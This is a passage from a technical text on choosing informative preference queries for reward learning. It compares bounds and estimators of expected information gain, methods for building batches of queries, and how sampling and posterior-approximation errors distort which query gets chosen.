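The average in the denominator includes $\theta_1$, which tends to give a high probability to the answer simulated from it. That makes the denominator too large and the score too low. Leaving $\theta_1$ out gives the nested Monte Carlo estimator, whose expected value is an upper bound on the information gain. After some answers have arrived, all the samples come from the current posterior instead of the prior, as *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) describes. *PASOA* (2024) draws these posterior samples with sequential Monte Carlo.

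The sample estimator for two-way comparisons is the same lower bound with the answer summed out. All $M$ samples come from the same distribution, so any of them could have generated the answer. Average over all $M$ choices, and weight each possible answer by its probability instead of simulating it. The bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_y P(y \mid Q,\theta_m)\,\ln\frac{M\,P(y \mid Q,\theta_m)}{\sum_{m'}P(y \mid Q,\theta_{m'})}\right],$$

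and the expression inside the brackets is the sample estimator. Its average is therefore never above the EIG, for any number of answers. The samples need not be independent, because the concavity argument requires only that each one follow the posterior. A single score can still exceed the EIG because of sampling noise.

The same samples also give an upper bound with almost no extra computation. For each sample, the program compares its prediction with the average prediction of the other $M-1$ samples. In the earlier example with answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the lower score was 0.294 bits, the jackknife value is 0.385 bits, and the upper score is 0.508 bits. The upper score breaks down when one sample assigns high probability to an answer to which all the others assign almost none, because it divides by a number close to zero.

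Like the sample estimator, the contrastive lower bound cannot exceed $\ln M$. This limit is harmless for a two-way comparison, because two samples are enough to allow a score of 1 bit. For batches, it can remove most of the difference in score between a good choice and a mediocre one. Suppose the answers to one batch identify with certainty which of 1,024 equally likely parts of the posterior is the right one, so its EIG is 10 bits. Another batch does the same with 128 parts and has an EIG of 7 bits. With 100 samples the limit is 6.64 bits, and the batches score 6.55 and 5.98 bits on average, a difference of about 0.6 bits instead of 3.

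A common mistake is to score a batch of queries by adding their individual EIGs. This sum is the upper bound obtained when $q(y)$ treats the answers as independent and gives each one its correct probability, and it is loosest for near-duplicate queries. For example, a query that distinguishes two equally likely reward functions with 95% reliability has an EIG of 0.71 bits. Adding its EIG twice gives 1.43 bits, but asking it twice yields only 0.88 bits if the person answers independently each time.

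*Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound* (Tsilifis, Ghanem and Hajali, 2015) also avoids fitting anything. It assumes Gaussian measurement noise with a fixed covariance, so the noise entropy is the same for every experiment and only the entropy of the predicted answer matters. Jensen's inequality bounds that entropy from below by $-\ln\int p(y)^2\,dy$, and simulated answers give an unbiased estimate of the integral. In the rating example, the bound is 1.046 nats.

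When the answers are discrete, the integral becomes $\sum_y p(y)^2$, which is one minus the volume-removal score. Volume removal therefore maximises a lower bound on the first entropy in the EIG formula. This would be a reasonable criterion if the noise entropy were the same for every query, but for preference queries the noise entropy varies.

*Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm, 2026) derives the newest bounds from signal-to-noise ratios. These bounds replace sampling with calculations that use only covariance and Fisher information matrices. They are exact for linear models with Gaussian noise but loosen as the model becomes more nonlinear, and a choice between two options is far from the linear-Gaussian case.

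### Fitted bounds against nested Monte Carlo

Most of the evidence on fitted bounds comes from *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019), by Foster, Jankowiak, Bingham and colleagues. It compares four estimators:

- **Variational posterior:** the Barber-Agakov lower bound. It needs simulated answers but not their probabilities.
- **Variational marginal:** the upper bound with a fitted distribution of answers.
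- **Variational nested Monte Carlo:** an upper bound that uses a fitted $q(\theta \mid y)$ to draw the inner samples and corrects them with importance weights. The Laplace method in the previous section searches for a peak for every answer, while this estimator learns one rule for all of them.
- **Marginal plus likelihood:** separate fits for $p(y)$ and $P(y \mid Q,\theta)$, for models that can only simulate answers. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

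With $T$ samples and gradient steps in total, the error of the fitted estimators falls as $T^{-1/2}$, compared with $T^{-1/3}$ for nested Monte Carlo, but only if the family of distributions contains the true one. Otherwise they converge at that rate to the wrong value, except for variational nested Monte Carlo, where adding inner samples removes the remaining bias at the slower $T^{-1/3}$ rate. The proof also assumes that the fitting problem is strongly convex, but training a neural network may end at a poor local optimum. In a test with 5,000 steps and samples in total, using 50% to 90% of them for fitting gave the smallest error.

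The preference task, one of four in the benchmark, was to find the price at which a person is indifferent to an offer. The simulated person answered on a slider with noise that grew with the price, and extreme answers clustered at its ends. Each estimator had 10 seconds to score a grid of prices. The table combines the published bias and variance into a typical error, in nats.

| Estimator | Typical error |
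|---|---|
| Variational marginal | 0.06 |
| Variational nested Monte Carlo | 0.11 |
| Variational posterior | 0.23 |
| Neural-style critic (Donsker-Varadhan) | 0.32 |
| Ratio estimation by logistic regression | 0.38 |
| Nested Monte Carlo | 0.40 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.43 |

The best-performing estimator had an advantage, since its family contained the true distribution of answers and the reference values came from running the same estimator to convergence. The comparison between the variational posterior and Laplace is more informative. Both assumed a Gaussian posterior, but the variational posterior used the Gaussian that gave the tightest bound and had about half the error of Laplace. Laplace did best in another task, where the posterior was Gaussian.

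In a second preference experiment, simulated people made 20 successive comparisons between two baskets of three goods, answering on a slider. Their answers were noisy when the baskets were very different, and they were predictably indifferent between very similar ones. An informative query therefore needed baskets that differed enough but had nearly equal predicted value. The program fitted a distribution of answers with a spike at each end of the slider and a transformed Gaussian between them. Queries chosen with the resulting upper bound recovered the true preferences faster than queries chosen by nested Monte Carlo, while random queries revealed almost nothing.

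Foster and colleagues repeated the basket experiment with contrastive lower bounds, allowing 120 seconds per query, and learned even faster. They optimized the bound and the query together by gradient ascent, so part of the improvement may come from a better search for queries. They suggest that plain contrastive samples worked well because, after many answers, one more hardly changes the posterior, so samples from the current posterior are already close to the region that explains the next answer. The Barber-Agakov bound did worse on this task.

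The 2019 study also tested people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each of ten runs, eight participants answered ten questions about pairs of cartoon faces that differed in mouth and eyebrows. The program had 30 seconds to update its model and choose among 36 questions. It used the marginal-plus-likelihood estimator because differences between participants were nuisance quantities. The chosen questions left less uncertainty about the effects shared by all participants than random questions did. The comparison measured only the model's uncertainty, so it does not show that the model predicted people better.

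### Critics for models that can only simulate answers

Some models can generate an answer but cannot compute its probability. For example, a simulated annotator might read a response, form several hidden impressions and then write a comment. Computing the comment's probability would require summing over every possible set of impressions.

A critic avoids this calculation. It is a function $f(\theta, y)$, usually a neural network, that scores how well an answer fits a setting of the parameters. To derive a bound, let $q(\theta \mid y) = \pi(\theta)e^{f(\theta,y)}/Z(y)$ in the Barber-Agakov bound. The density $\pi(\theta)$ cancels and leaves $\mathbb{E}[f] - \mathbb{E}[\ln Z(y)]$. Since $\ln Z \le Z/e$ for every positive $Z$,

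$$\mathrm{EIG} \ge \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta,y)\big] - \frac1e\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\theta)\,p(y)}\big[e^{f(\theta,y)}\big].$$

The first average uses parameters paired with the answers they generated, and the second uses unrelated pairs made by shuffling. Training raises the scores of true pairs relative to shuffled ones. Steven Kleinegesse and Michael Gutmann applied this bound, known as NWJ after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, to experimental design.

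The weakness is that the second term averages an exponential, and this average can depend on a few rare pairs. In the rating example with the best possible critic, the second term has a variance of $e^{2\,\mathrm{EIG}} - 1$ per pair, which is 10 when the noise variance is 0.1 and 1,000 when it is 0.001. With 1,000 shuffled pairs, the typical error in the second term is 0.1 nats in the first case and 1 nat in the second. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that related critics can have variance that grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

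They also found that existing estimators fail basic consistency checks. One is additivity, which requires the estimate for two independent sources of information to equal the sum of their separate estimates. An estimator that fails this check could favour or penalise a batch merely for its size.

The formula for the Donsker-Varadhan critic in the benchmark above is a lower bound, but Poole and colleagues show that estimating its logarithm term from samples gives a value that is neither a lower nor an upper bound. A contrastive critic has much lower variance, but its estimate is again limited to $\ln M$. Poole and colleagues also define a family of bounds between these two extremes, which let a designer accept some variance in exchange for a higher limit.

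### Normalising flows for awkward posteriors

The Barber-Agakov bound also works for simulation-only models, and it avoids the exponential. Its accuracy depends on the shape of $q$, and a Gaussian can be badly wrong. Dong, Jacobsen and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design with Normalizing Flows*, use a more flexible family. A normalising flow starts from a standard Gaussian and passes it through a series of reversible transformations:

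1. Split the variables into two halves.
2. Use a neural network to compute a shift and a scale for one half from the other half and the answer.
3. Apply them, swap the roles of the halves, and repeat.

Each step is easy to reverse, and its scales alone determine how much it stretches the density. The program can therefore evaluate $q(\theta \mid y)$ exactly, even when this density has several peaks.

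In a problem with three parameters and one design setting, the Gaussian version led to the wrong design. The flow closely matched a reference calculation and led to the right design, but it took longer to train. The extra training time matters for preference queries because their answers are quick to simulate.

In a problem with 21 parameters and 400 design settings, the simple distributions gave a lower bound of 12.07 nats for their chosen design, and the flow gave 20.94 for its own. Nested Monte Carlo put the two designs at 24.28 and 24.91. The designs were thus nearly equal in quality although their bounds were almost 9 nats apart. (The reference values may be too high, since nested Monte Carlo overestimates on average.)

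Dong and colleagues also compared the two directions of approximation on an industrial coating process with three unknown parameters. The upper bound was tighter with ten measurements, and the lower bound was tighter with 50. Whichever has fewer dimensions, the answer or the parameters, is usually easier to fit. Preference queries normally have short answers and many reward parameters, which favours fitting the distribution of answers.

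### How much information samples can certify

Even with a better critic, the number of samples can limit how large a lower bound can be. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider methods that use only $N$ samples to compute a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence for any distribution. They prove that when $N$ is at least 50, the bound from any such method is at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats with at least 96% probability.

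Rare events can change mutual information greatly without appearing in the data. $N$ samples miss an event of probability $1/N$ at least a quarter of the time. A method that must be right for every distribution has to allow for events missing from the sample, so it cannot return a large value.

For 1,000 samples the limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits. A single comparison conveys at most 1 bit and a batch of 20 at most 20 bits, so the theorem restricts neither. It could matter for very large batches or long written answers. The theorem also does not rule out methods that use known distributions. If the current posterior is Gaussian, for instance, the Barber-Agakov bound can use its exact entropy, which cannot be determined from samples alone. McAllester and Stratos also suggest estimating the two entropies separately and giving up the guarantee.

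### When a valid bound ranks queries wrongly

A lower bound can be correct for every query and still rank the queries wrongly, because the gap between the bound and the EIG can differ between queries. Suppose four reward functions are equally likely, one for each combination of two yes-or-no properties. Query A reveals the first property with 90% reliability. Query B reveals whether the two properties match, with 95% reliability. Their EIGs are 0.531 and 0.714 bits, so B is better.

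Suppose $q(\theta \mid y)$ treats the two properties as independent. This is accurate after query A. After query B, each property on its own is still 50-50, so $q$ cannot represent what the answer revealed, and the lower bound is zero. A program that maximised the bound would choose query A.

An upper bound reveals the problem. Suppose the fitted distribution of answers is slightly wrong, at 60-40 instead of 50-50.

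| Query | True EIG | Lower bound, independent $q$ | Lower bound, joint $q$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.560 |
| B | 0.714 | 0 | 0.690 | 0.743 |

With the independent $q$, the information gain of query B could be anywhere from 0 to 0.743 bits, so B can't yet be ranked against A and needs a better fit. The joint $q$ can represent a match between the properties, although here it sets the answer's reliability at 90% instead of 95%. B's lower bound is then 0.690 bits, which exceeds A's upper bound of 0.560, so B ranks higher even though neither bound is exact.

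Linear rewards produce the same problem when $q$ is a Gaussian with independent weights. Suppose two weights each have variance 1. A rating of the first weight with noise variance 0.1 gives 1.199 nats of information, as does an equally precise rating of the two weights' sum divided by $\sqrt2$. The bound is exact for the first rating but only 0.606 nats for the second, because the second answer makes the weights correlated and $q$ cannot represent that correlation. Most comparisons involve several features, so a program using this $q$ would underestimate their information gain and favour queries that isolate one feature.

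The sample estimator also underestimates some queries more than others. For example, a query on which 1% of the posterior confidently disagrees with the rest has an information gain of 0.081 bits, and one with mild, widespread disagreement has a gain of 0.070 bits. With 20 samples, their average estimates are 0.055 and about 0.067 bits, so the order is wrong even without sampling noise. With 100 samples, the averages are 0.073 and 0.069 bits, and the order is correct.

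Foster and colleagues used paired bounds on a drug-discovery problem where the task was to choose which compounds to test, given a predicted binding score for each. The experiment had 100 yes-or-no outcomes, which have far too many joint combinations to list. The lower bound was adaptive contrastive estimation (ACE), which draws its contrastive samples from a fitted $q(\theta \mid y)$, and the upper bound was variational nested Monte Carlo.

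| Source of the design | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised with ACE | 1.0835 | 1.0852 |
| Optimised with prior contrastive estimation | 1.0825 | 1.0839 |
| Optimised with Barber-Agakov | 1.0780 | 1.0794 |
| Published expert design | 1.0191 | 1.0227 |

According to the bounds, all three optimised designs have a higher expected information gain than the expert's, and both contrastive designs have a higher gain than the Barber-Agakov design. The intervals for the two contrastive designs overlap, so the bounds do not show which of them is better. The program estimates each bound from samples, so we can rank one design above another only when the gap between their intervals is clearly larger than the sampling error.

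### Which preference queries need these methods

For a two-way comparison, or any query with a short list of possible answers, the sample estimator is enough. It gives a lower bound that tightens with more posterior samples. Fitting a separate $q$ for each query would also take far too long, almost six days for a pool of 500,000 comparisons even at one second per query. If the leading candidates are close, the program can compute the leave-one-out upper bound for them and draw more samples until their intervals no longer overlap.

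Fitting a distribution is worthwhile when the possible answers cannot all be listed and nested Monte Carlo is too slow, as with long rankings, large batches or several simultaneous continuous ratings. If the model can compute the probability of any given answer, the designer can fit a distribution of answers for the upper bound and use $M$ contrastive samples for the lower bound. $M$ must be large enough that $\ln M$ is well above the scores being compared.

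Critics and the Barber-Agakov bound are mainly useful when answers are free text and the model can only simulate them. With a large neural reward model, a distribution over all the parameters is too hard to fit, so the designer has to measure information about a smaller quantity, such as the rewards of a few important options. These methods also require the simulated answers to resemble what people would write, and computing a bound does not test this.

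## Searching for the query with the highest estimated score

A program that can score queries must still find one that scores well. It may choose from a fixed pool, adjust the options being compared in a continuous space, or assemble a batch of queries to ask together. The search also introduces a new error, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate.

### Fixed pools

A pool of $N$ options contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling $N$ roughly quadruples the work. With 10,000 options and 100 posterior samples, a table of one million rewards yields five billion answer probabilities. Each pair's score depends only on this table, so many processors can score separate blocks of pairs in parallel. Storing all five billion probabilities as 32-bit numbers would take 20 GB, so each processor should keep only the few best pairs in its block.

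Scoring a random subset of the pairs is often enough. A random draw of 10,000 pairs has a 99.3% chance of including at least one of the best 25,000 out of 50 million. This is much worse than scoring every pair only if a handful of pairs are far better than the rest.

The program can also rule out some pairs without scoring them. Suppose the reward is linear, the weights lie in the unit ball and $\beta = 1$. The reward difference then cannot exceed the length of the feature difference $\psi$, so no posterior sample gives either answer a probability above $\sigma(\lVert\psi\rVert)$. It follows that

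$$\mathrm{EIG} \le 1 - h_2\big(\sigma(\lVert\psi\rVert)\big) \text{ bits}.$$

If the best pair so far scores 0.3 bits, the program can skip every pair whose feature difference is shorter than 1.45. The same limit applies to the sample estimate, so this filter never removes the pair with the highest estimated score.

### Trajectories that the program can adjust

When a robot can generate new movements, a query consists of an initial state and two sequences of control inputs. For an arm with seven control inputs and 19 time steps, that is 266 numbers plus the initial state. If the robot's dynamics and features are smooth, the sample estimator is a smooth function of these numbers, so an optimiser can follow its gradient to queries with higher estimated scores.

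Let $z_m$ be the scaled reward difference under posterior sample $m$, so that $p_m = \sigma(z_m)$. Differentiating the sample estimator gives, in nats,

$$\nabla \widehat{\mathrm{EIG}} = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(1-p_m)\left[z_m - \ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}\right]\nabla z_m.$$

A step in this direction tends to raise the reward difference for samples that give "A" an above-average probability and lower it for the others, so the samples' predictions differ more. For the earlier query with answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, enlarging every reward difference by 10% raises the score from 0.294 to 0.337 bits.

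The search should not start from two identical trajectories. Every $z_m$ is then zero and $\bar p$ is 1/2, so the formula gives a zero gradient and the search never moves. Adding a small random difference between the trajectories avoids this.

Gradient ascent can also stop at a local optimum. For example, a pair of movements that tests speed against clearance and a pair that tests speed against smoothness might each score higher than all of their neighbours. The usual remedy is to restart from several random points. If each start has a 20% chance of reaching the best optimum, ten starts find it 89% of the time. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) found that continuous search performed poorly on a lunar-landing task and a tossing task, and they suspected local optima. Their methods that chose queries from a pool avoided the problem.

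Simulation usually takes most of the time. If the simulator cannot supply derivatives, the program has to change each of the 266 inputs slightly and simulate the affected trajectory again. One gradient then requires 268 simulated trajectories, and a search with ten starts of 50 steps requires 134,000. By comparison, simulating 1,000 trajectories from the same initial state would provide 499,500 pairs. A reasonable compromise is to score a pool of pairs, then start a short continuous search from the best few.

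### Improving a bound and the query together

The search above evaluates each query carefully before moving to the next. Foster and colleagues merge the two tasks. Their method adjusts the query and the fitted distribution $q(\theta \mid y)$ at the same time, using a variational lower bound on the EIG:

1. Start with a random query and an untrained $q$.
2. Draw a small set of posterior samples and simulate answers to the current query.
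3. Estimate the gradient of the lower bound with respect to both the query and the parameters of $q$.
4. Take a small step in both, then return to step 2 with new samples.

The early estimates of the EIG are poor, but they only need to move the query in roughly the right direction. As the query changes less, $q$ becomes more accurate for that query and nearby ones. The bound must be a lower bound so that the program can maximise it over both the query and $q$. With an upper bound, the program would have to minimise over $q$ while maximising over queries, which is harder.

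The gradient in step 3 is noisy because changing the query also changes which answers are likely. For continuous answers, the program can write each answer as a smooth function of the query and a fixed random number, then differentiate through that function. If there are only a few possible answers, it can sum over all of them instead. A two-way comparison also needs no fitted $q$, because the sample estimator is already a lower bound, so the method reduces to gradient ascent on that estimator with new posterior samples at every step.

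The advantage of gradient methods grows with the number of design settings. On a regression problem with 400 settings, Foster and colleagues compared three gradient methods with random search and Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier scores to decide where to look next. The gradient methods found designs with lower bounds on EIG of 16.1 to 16.6 nats, while the upper bounds for the other two searches were 9.4 and 9.6 nats. In a separate problem about dividing an advertising budget among regions, Bayesian optimisation fell behind with six or more regions even though it received exact EIG values, so the weakness there was in the search rather than in noisy scores.

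*Nesterov-Aided Stochastic Gradient Methods Using Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Design Optimization* (Carlon, Dia and colleagues, 2018) combines a similar search with the Laplace approximation. In the paper's engineering examples, the method needed up to 100,000 times fewer model evaluations than gradient descent with nested Monte Carlo. It still finds only local maxima, and its formulas assume Gaussian measurement noise, which a choice between two options does not have.

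### Why the best queries make a poor batch

A program that asks one query at a time has to update the posterior and search again while the person waits. Asking a batch of queries between updates shortens the wait and lets several people answer in parallel. But the program must choose the whole batch before it sees any answers, and the highest-scoring queries are often nearly the same.

Suppose four reward functions are equally likely, one for each combination of two yes-or-no properties. Queries 1 and 2 are near-duplicates that reveal the first property with 95% reliability. Like the repeated query in the earlier example, each provides 0.71 bits alone, but the two together provide only 0.88. Query 3 reveals the second property with 90% reliability and provides 0.53 bits alone, but queries 1 and 3 together provide 1.24.

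The joint score measures what a whole batch would reveal:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(Q_1, \dots, Q_b) = H(y_1, \dots, y_b \mid D) - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y_i \mid Q_i, \theta)\big].$$

The second term is a simple sum because the model assumes that answers are independent once the reward parameters are known. The first term is harder to compute because, when the parameters are unknown, earlier answers help predict later ones. Each extra comparison doubles the number of possible answer sequences, since its answer can be either "A" or "B". There are also about $2.25 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose a batch of ten queries from a shortlist of 200.

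### Building a batch greedily

*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) avoids searching all these batches by adding one query at a time. (BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, is Houlsby and colleagues' name for scoring by EIG.) The method starts with the query that has the highest individual score. It then repeatedly computes the joint score of the current batch plus each remaining candidate and adds the best candidate, until the batch is full.

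To score candidates efficiently, the program stores a table with the probability of each of the $2^{n-1}$ joint answers to a batch of $n-1$ comparisons, under each of $M$ posterior samples. To score a candidate, the program multiplies this table by the candidate's answer probabilities and averages over the samples, which takes about $2^n M$ multiplications. When the table becomes too long, the program uses a random sample of the joint answers instead.

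Kirsch and colleagues worked with images in ten or more classes, so they could list every joint answer for only about the first four images in a batch. After that they used 10,000 sampled answers. The joint answers to two-way comparisons are much easier to list, because 13 comparisons have only 8,192. The limit of $\log_2 M$ bits still applies, so a large batch also needs many posterior samples.

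The joint score is submodular, meaning that a query adds no more to a batch than to any smaller batch contained in it. With exact scores, this guarantees that the greedy batch has at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the joint information of the best batch. Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk (2020), in *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions*, prove submodularity for any observations that are independent given the parameters. The objection to the guarantee for queries asked one at a time does not apply here, because the joint score averages over all the answers, and on average earlier answers never make a later one more informative.

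In tests on handwritten digits, Kirsch and colleagues requested labels in batches of ten. BatchBALD reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 when they chose the images with the highest individual scores. It did nearly as well as choosing images one at a time, with far less retraining. When they added two slightly altered copies of every image to the pool, choosing by individual score did worse than random selection, but BatchBALD still worked well.

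These experiments used dropout, and the mask has to stay the same across the whole batch, not just within one query. Otherwise the program cannot detect whether two answers depend on the same uncertain parameters.

### Choosing queries that differ

Other methods use individual scores and add a separate rule for diversity. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* starts with 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, keeps the 200 with the highest individual EIG, and chooses ten of them in one of several ways:

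- **Medoids:** group the feature differences $\psi$ into ten clusters and ask the most central query in each. A variant uses only queries on the outer boundary of the shortlist.
- **Successive elimination:** find the two closest queries, remove the one with the lower EIG, and repeat until ten remain.
- **Determinantal selection:** use a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets whose members differ.

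For determinantal selection, let $q_i$ be the individual score of query $i$, and let the similarity $S_{ij}$ fall from 1 towards 0 as the distance between $\psi_i$ and $\psi_j$ grows. The program forms a matrix with entries $q_i S_{ij} q_j$ and looks for the batch whose rows and columns have the largest determinant. For two queries, the determinant is

$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - S_{12}^2).$$

In the example with three queries, suppose queries 1 and 2, the near-duplicates, have a similarity of 0.95, and queries 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0.1. The determinant is then 0.025 for queries 1 and 2 and 0.142 for queries 1 and 3, so the rule selects the more diverse pair. Finding the best batch exactly is NP-hard, so the program again adds queries greedily.

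The paper tested these methods in five simulated robotics tasks, with 100 random reward functions per task and 60 or 90 error-free answers. Determinantal selection learned fastest in four tasks ($p < 0.005$), and successive elimination did best in the lunar-landing task. Taking the ten queries with the highest scores did worst or tied for worst in every task.

A search for the highest joint score also did worse than determinantal selection, but this does not show that the determinant is a better target. The search used simulated annealing, a form of random search, and was limited to the time taken by the slowest of the other methods. The comparison did not include the greedy joint method. By the formula above, that method takes about 400 million multiplications to build a batch of ten from 200 candidates with 1,000 samples. Scoring the original pool already requires computing 500 million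 answer probabilities, so the greedy method would have been feasible.

The method could also select redundant queries for two other reasons. A shortlist made from the top 0.04% of individual scores may consist mostly of near-duplicates. Also, swapping the two options in a query changes $\psi$ to $-\psi$, so the same question in reverse can look very different under ordinary distance. Clustering and elimination can correct for this by using the smaller of the distances to $\psi$ and $-\psi$.

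Generating queries in batches took 3 to 4 seconds per query, compared with 36 to 146 seconds when generating them one at a time with continuous search. In Bıyık and Sadigh's earlier version, which used volume removal, the times were about 4 to 6 seconds and 79 to 189 seconds. Part of this difference comes from replacing the continuous search with a stored pool, according to both papers. The rest comes from sampling the posterior and scoring the pool once every ten queries instead of for each query.

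Bıyık and Sadigh also tried successive elimination with ten people, who each answered 150 queries in a driving task and a tossing task. The learned driving looked sensible after about 70 queries and the tossing after about 100. The study had no comparison method, so it shows that people can use batches, but it doesn't show how many questions batches save or waste. Both papers suggest starting with small batches and making them larger later, since the first answers change the posterior most.

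### Randomised and covariance-based batches

Adding randomness is an even simpler way to avoid near-duplicates. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (Kirsch and Gal, 2021) draws queries without replacement, with probability proportional to their individual score raised to a power $\alpha$. The choice is uniformly random when $\alpha = 0$ and approaches picking the top-scoring queries as $\alpha$ grows. With $\alpha = 5$, a query with half the highest score is 32 times less likely to be drawn than the top-scoring query.

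In early tests on a digit dataset with duplicates, this method did better than BatchBALD with far less computation. Kirsch and Gal explain that BatchBALD's estimates get worse as batches grow, until it picks the later images almost at random. With two-way comparisons, that problem should start at larger batch sizes, because a batch has fewer possible combinations of answers.

The best power $\alpha$ depends on the pool. Suppose 100 queries are worth 0.5 bits each and the other 499,900 are worth 0.1. With $\alpha = 5$, only 38% of first draws come from the 100 better queries, because there are so many mediocre ones. With $\alpha = 8$, the share is 99%. Random selection also ignores similarity, so if most of the good queries are near-duplicates, most of the batch will be too.

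Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, still target the joint score but approximate it with less computation. They designed Large BatchBALD to match BatchBALD's quality on large batches and tested it on images and text.

In *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025) replace the joint score. They point out that BatchBALD can choose the same query twice when its answers are noisy. For example, a query that distinguishes two equally likely reward functions with 60% reliability yields 0.029 bits if the person answers it once and 0.057 bits if they answer it twice, so the second answer adds almost as much to the joint score as the first.

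Ober and colleagues attribute this to BatchBALD counting answer noise as uncertainty about the model. But the score is correct if the person's errors are independent, because repeating a noisy measurement then adds information. Independence is the doubtful assumption, since someone who sees the same comparison twice may remember their first answer and repeat it.

Their score uses the covariance matrix $C$ of the answer probabilities across the posterior, and for two-way comparisons it ranks batches by $\log\det C$. For two queries, the determinant is $v_1 v_2 (1-\rho^2)$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of their answer probabilities and $\rho$ is their correlation. Exact duplicates have $\rho = 1$ and a determinant of zero, so the program never asks the same question twice. In the three-query example, queries 1 and 3 have a determinant of 0.032. The program does not list joint answers,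 and its work grows with the square of the batch size instead of doubling with each query.

For a single comparison, this score ranks queries by the variance of the answer probability, whereas EIG approximately ranks them by that variance divided by the answer noise. The covariance matrix becomes singular when the batch has at least as many queries as there are posterior samples. Ober and colleagues avoid this with shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one. With an ensemble of five networks, the score of a batch of ten queries would therefore depend heavily on the shrinkage.

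On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their method was more accurate than BatchBALD and selected images much faster in batches of 10 and 50. They ran each test five times and excluded training time from the timings. The paper has no comparable test on preference data, so the method's advantage for two-way comparisons remains uncertain.

### The winning score is usually too high

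All these searches favour queries whose scores happen to be too high. Suppose 1,000 queries have the same small EIG and independent errors, and their answer probabilities vary in the roughly Gaussian way assumed earlier. With five samples, the chi-squared distribution of a single score then puts one score in 1,000 above 3.7 times the true EIG, and the highest of the 1,000 scores averages about 3.9 times the true EIG. With 100 samples, both multiples are about 1.5.

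If all the queries are equally good, this error affects a stopping rule but not the quality of the chosen query. It is more harmful when good queries are rare. The last column below adds one query worth 0.12 bits to 1,000 queries worth 0.05 bits each, under the same assumptions.

| Samples $M$ | Highest of 1,000 equal queries, relative to true EIG | Chance that the 0.12-bit query wins |
|---|---|---|
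| 5 | 3.9 | 9% |
| 20 | 2.3 | 45% |
| 100 | 1.5 | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | nearly 100% |

With five samples, the program usually misses the good query and loses more than half of the information it could have gained.

Assuming independent errors is pessimistic when a linear reward has few features and every query uses the same posterior samples. A query's score is then inflated only if the samples happen to spread too widely along its feature difference, and with four features there are few independent directions. For a Gaussian posterior and 100 samples, the largest overestimate across all directions averages about 30%, however many queries the pool contains. Neural reward models can have many more independent directions, so the table is a better guide for them.

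Rescoring the leading candidates removes most of the overestimate if the second round uses new posterior samples. Averaging the old and new scores would bring some of it back. Choosing the best of 20 equally good finalists also inflates the new score, but only by about 3% with 10,000 samples. If a stopping rule needs an unbiased comparison with a cost, the program can score the winner again with a third set of samples. This final rescoring is also useful after a continuous search, because an optimiser that uses one fixed set of samples can adjust the query to fit their errors.

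**Using more samples on close contenders.** The program can also rescore in several stages, using more samples per query as fewer queries remain. For example, it can score 1,000 queries with 100 samples each and keep the best 250. It then scores those with 400 fresh samples each and keeps 62, scores these with 1,600 and keeps 16, and scores the last 16 with 6,400. This takes about 400,000 answer computations, compared with 6.4 million for using 6,400 samples on every query. Foster and colleagues cite earlier experimental-design software that divides computation between candidates in a similar way.

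The search can stop when the difference between the leading candidates is too small to matter. If two queries have expected information gains of 0.100 and 0.095 bits, choosing the wrong one loses 0.005 bits. Twenty such mistakes lose about as much information as one extra question provides, so it is rarely worth making a person wait while the program determines which query is better. The designer can set a tolerance, such as 5% of the highest score, and let the program ask any candidate that scores within that tolerance of the leader.

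## How errors in the posterior change which query is chosen

Drawing more posterior samples reduces sampling noise but cannot correct an approximation that describes the wrong distribution. Such an error affects which query is chosen only if it changes the order of the queries' scores. Some large errors barely change this order, but an error can reverse it even when each weight's mean and variance look right.

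### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose an approximation predicts the probability $p$ of each answer correctly but makes the variance $s^2$ of every reward difference ten times too small. When the variances are small, EIG is roughly $\tfrac12 p(1-p)s^2$, so every score falls by the same factor and the program asks the same question. The error matters only if the program uses a stopping rule that compares information with cost, in which case it would stop too early.

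When the variances are larger, multiplying them all by the same factor can change the ranking of the queries, but the loss is usually small. In the earlier table of shortcuts, a query with $m = 0$ and $s^2 = 1$ was worth 0.094 nats, and one with $m = 2$ and $s^2 = 2$ was worth 0.103. Dividing both variances by ten gives scores of 0.0121 and 0.0108, so the program picks the first query and gains 0.009 nats less than it would have from the second.

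Errors that differ between directions are more harmful. Suppose a person's weights on speed and clearance each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. One query offers a movement with one more unit of both features, so its reward difference is the sum of the weights, which has variance $1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8$. Another trades a unit of speed for a unit of clearance, so its reward difference is the difference between the weights, which has variance $1 + 1 - 1.8 = 0.2$.

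A factorised (mean-field) variational fit approximates the posterior with the closest distribution in which the weights are independent. It gives each weight the variance it would have if the other weight were known, which is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. Both queries then have a variance of 0.38. The table assumes the average prediction for each query is 50-50.

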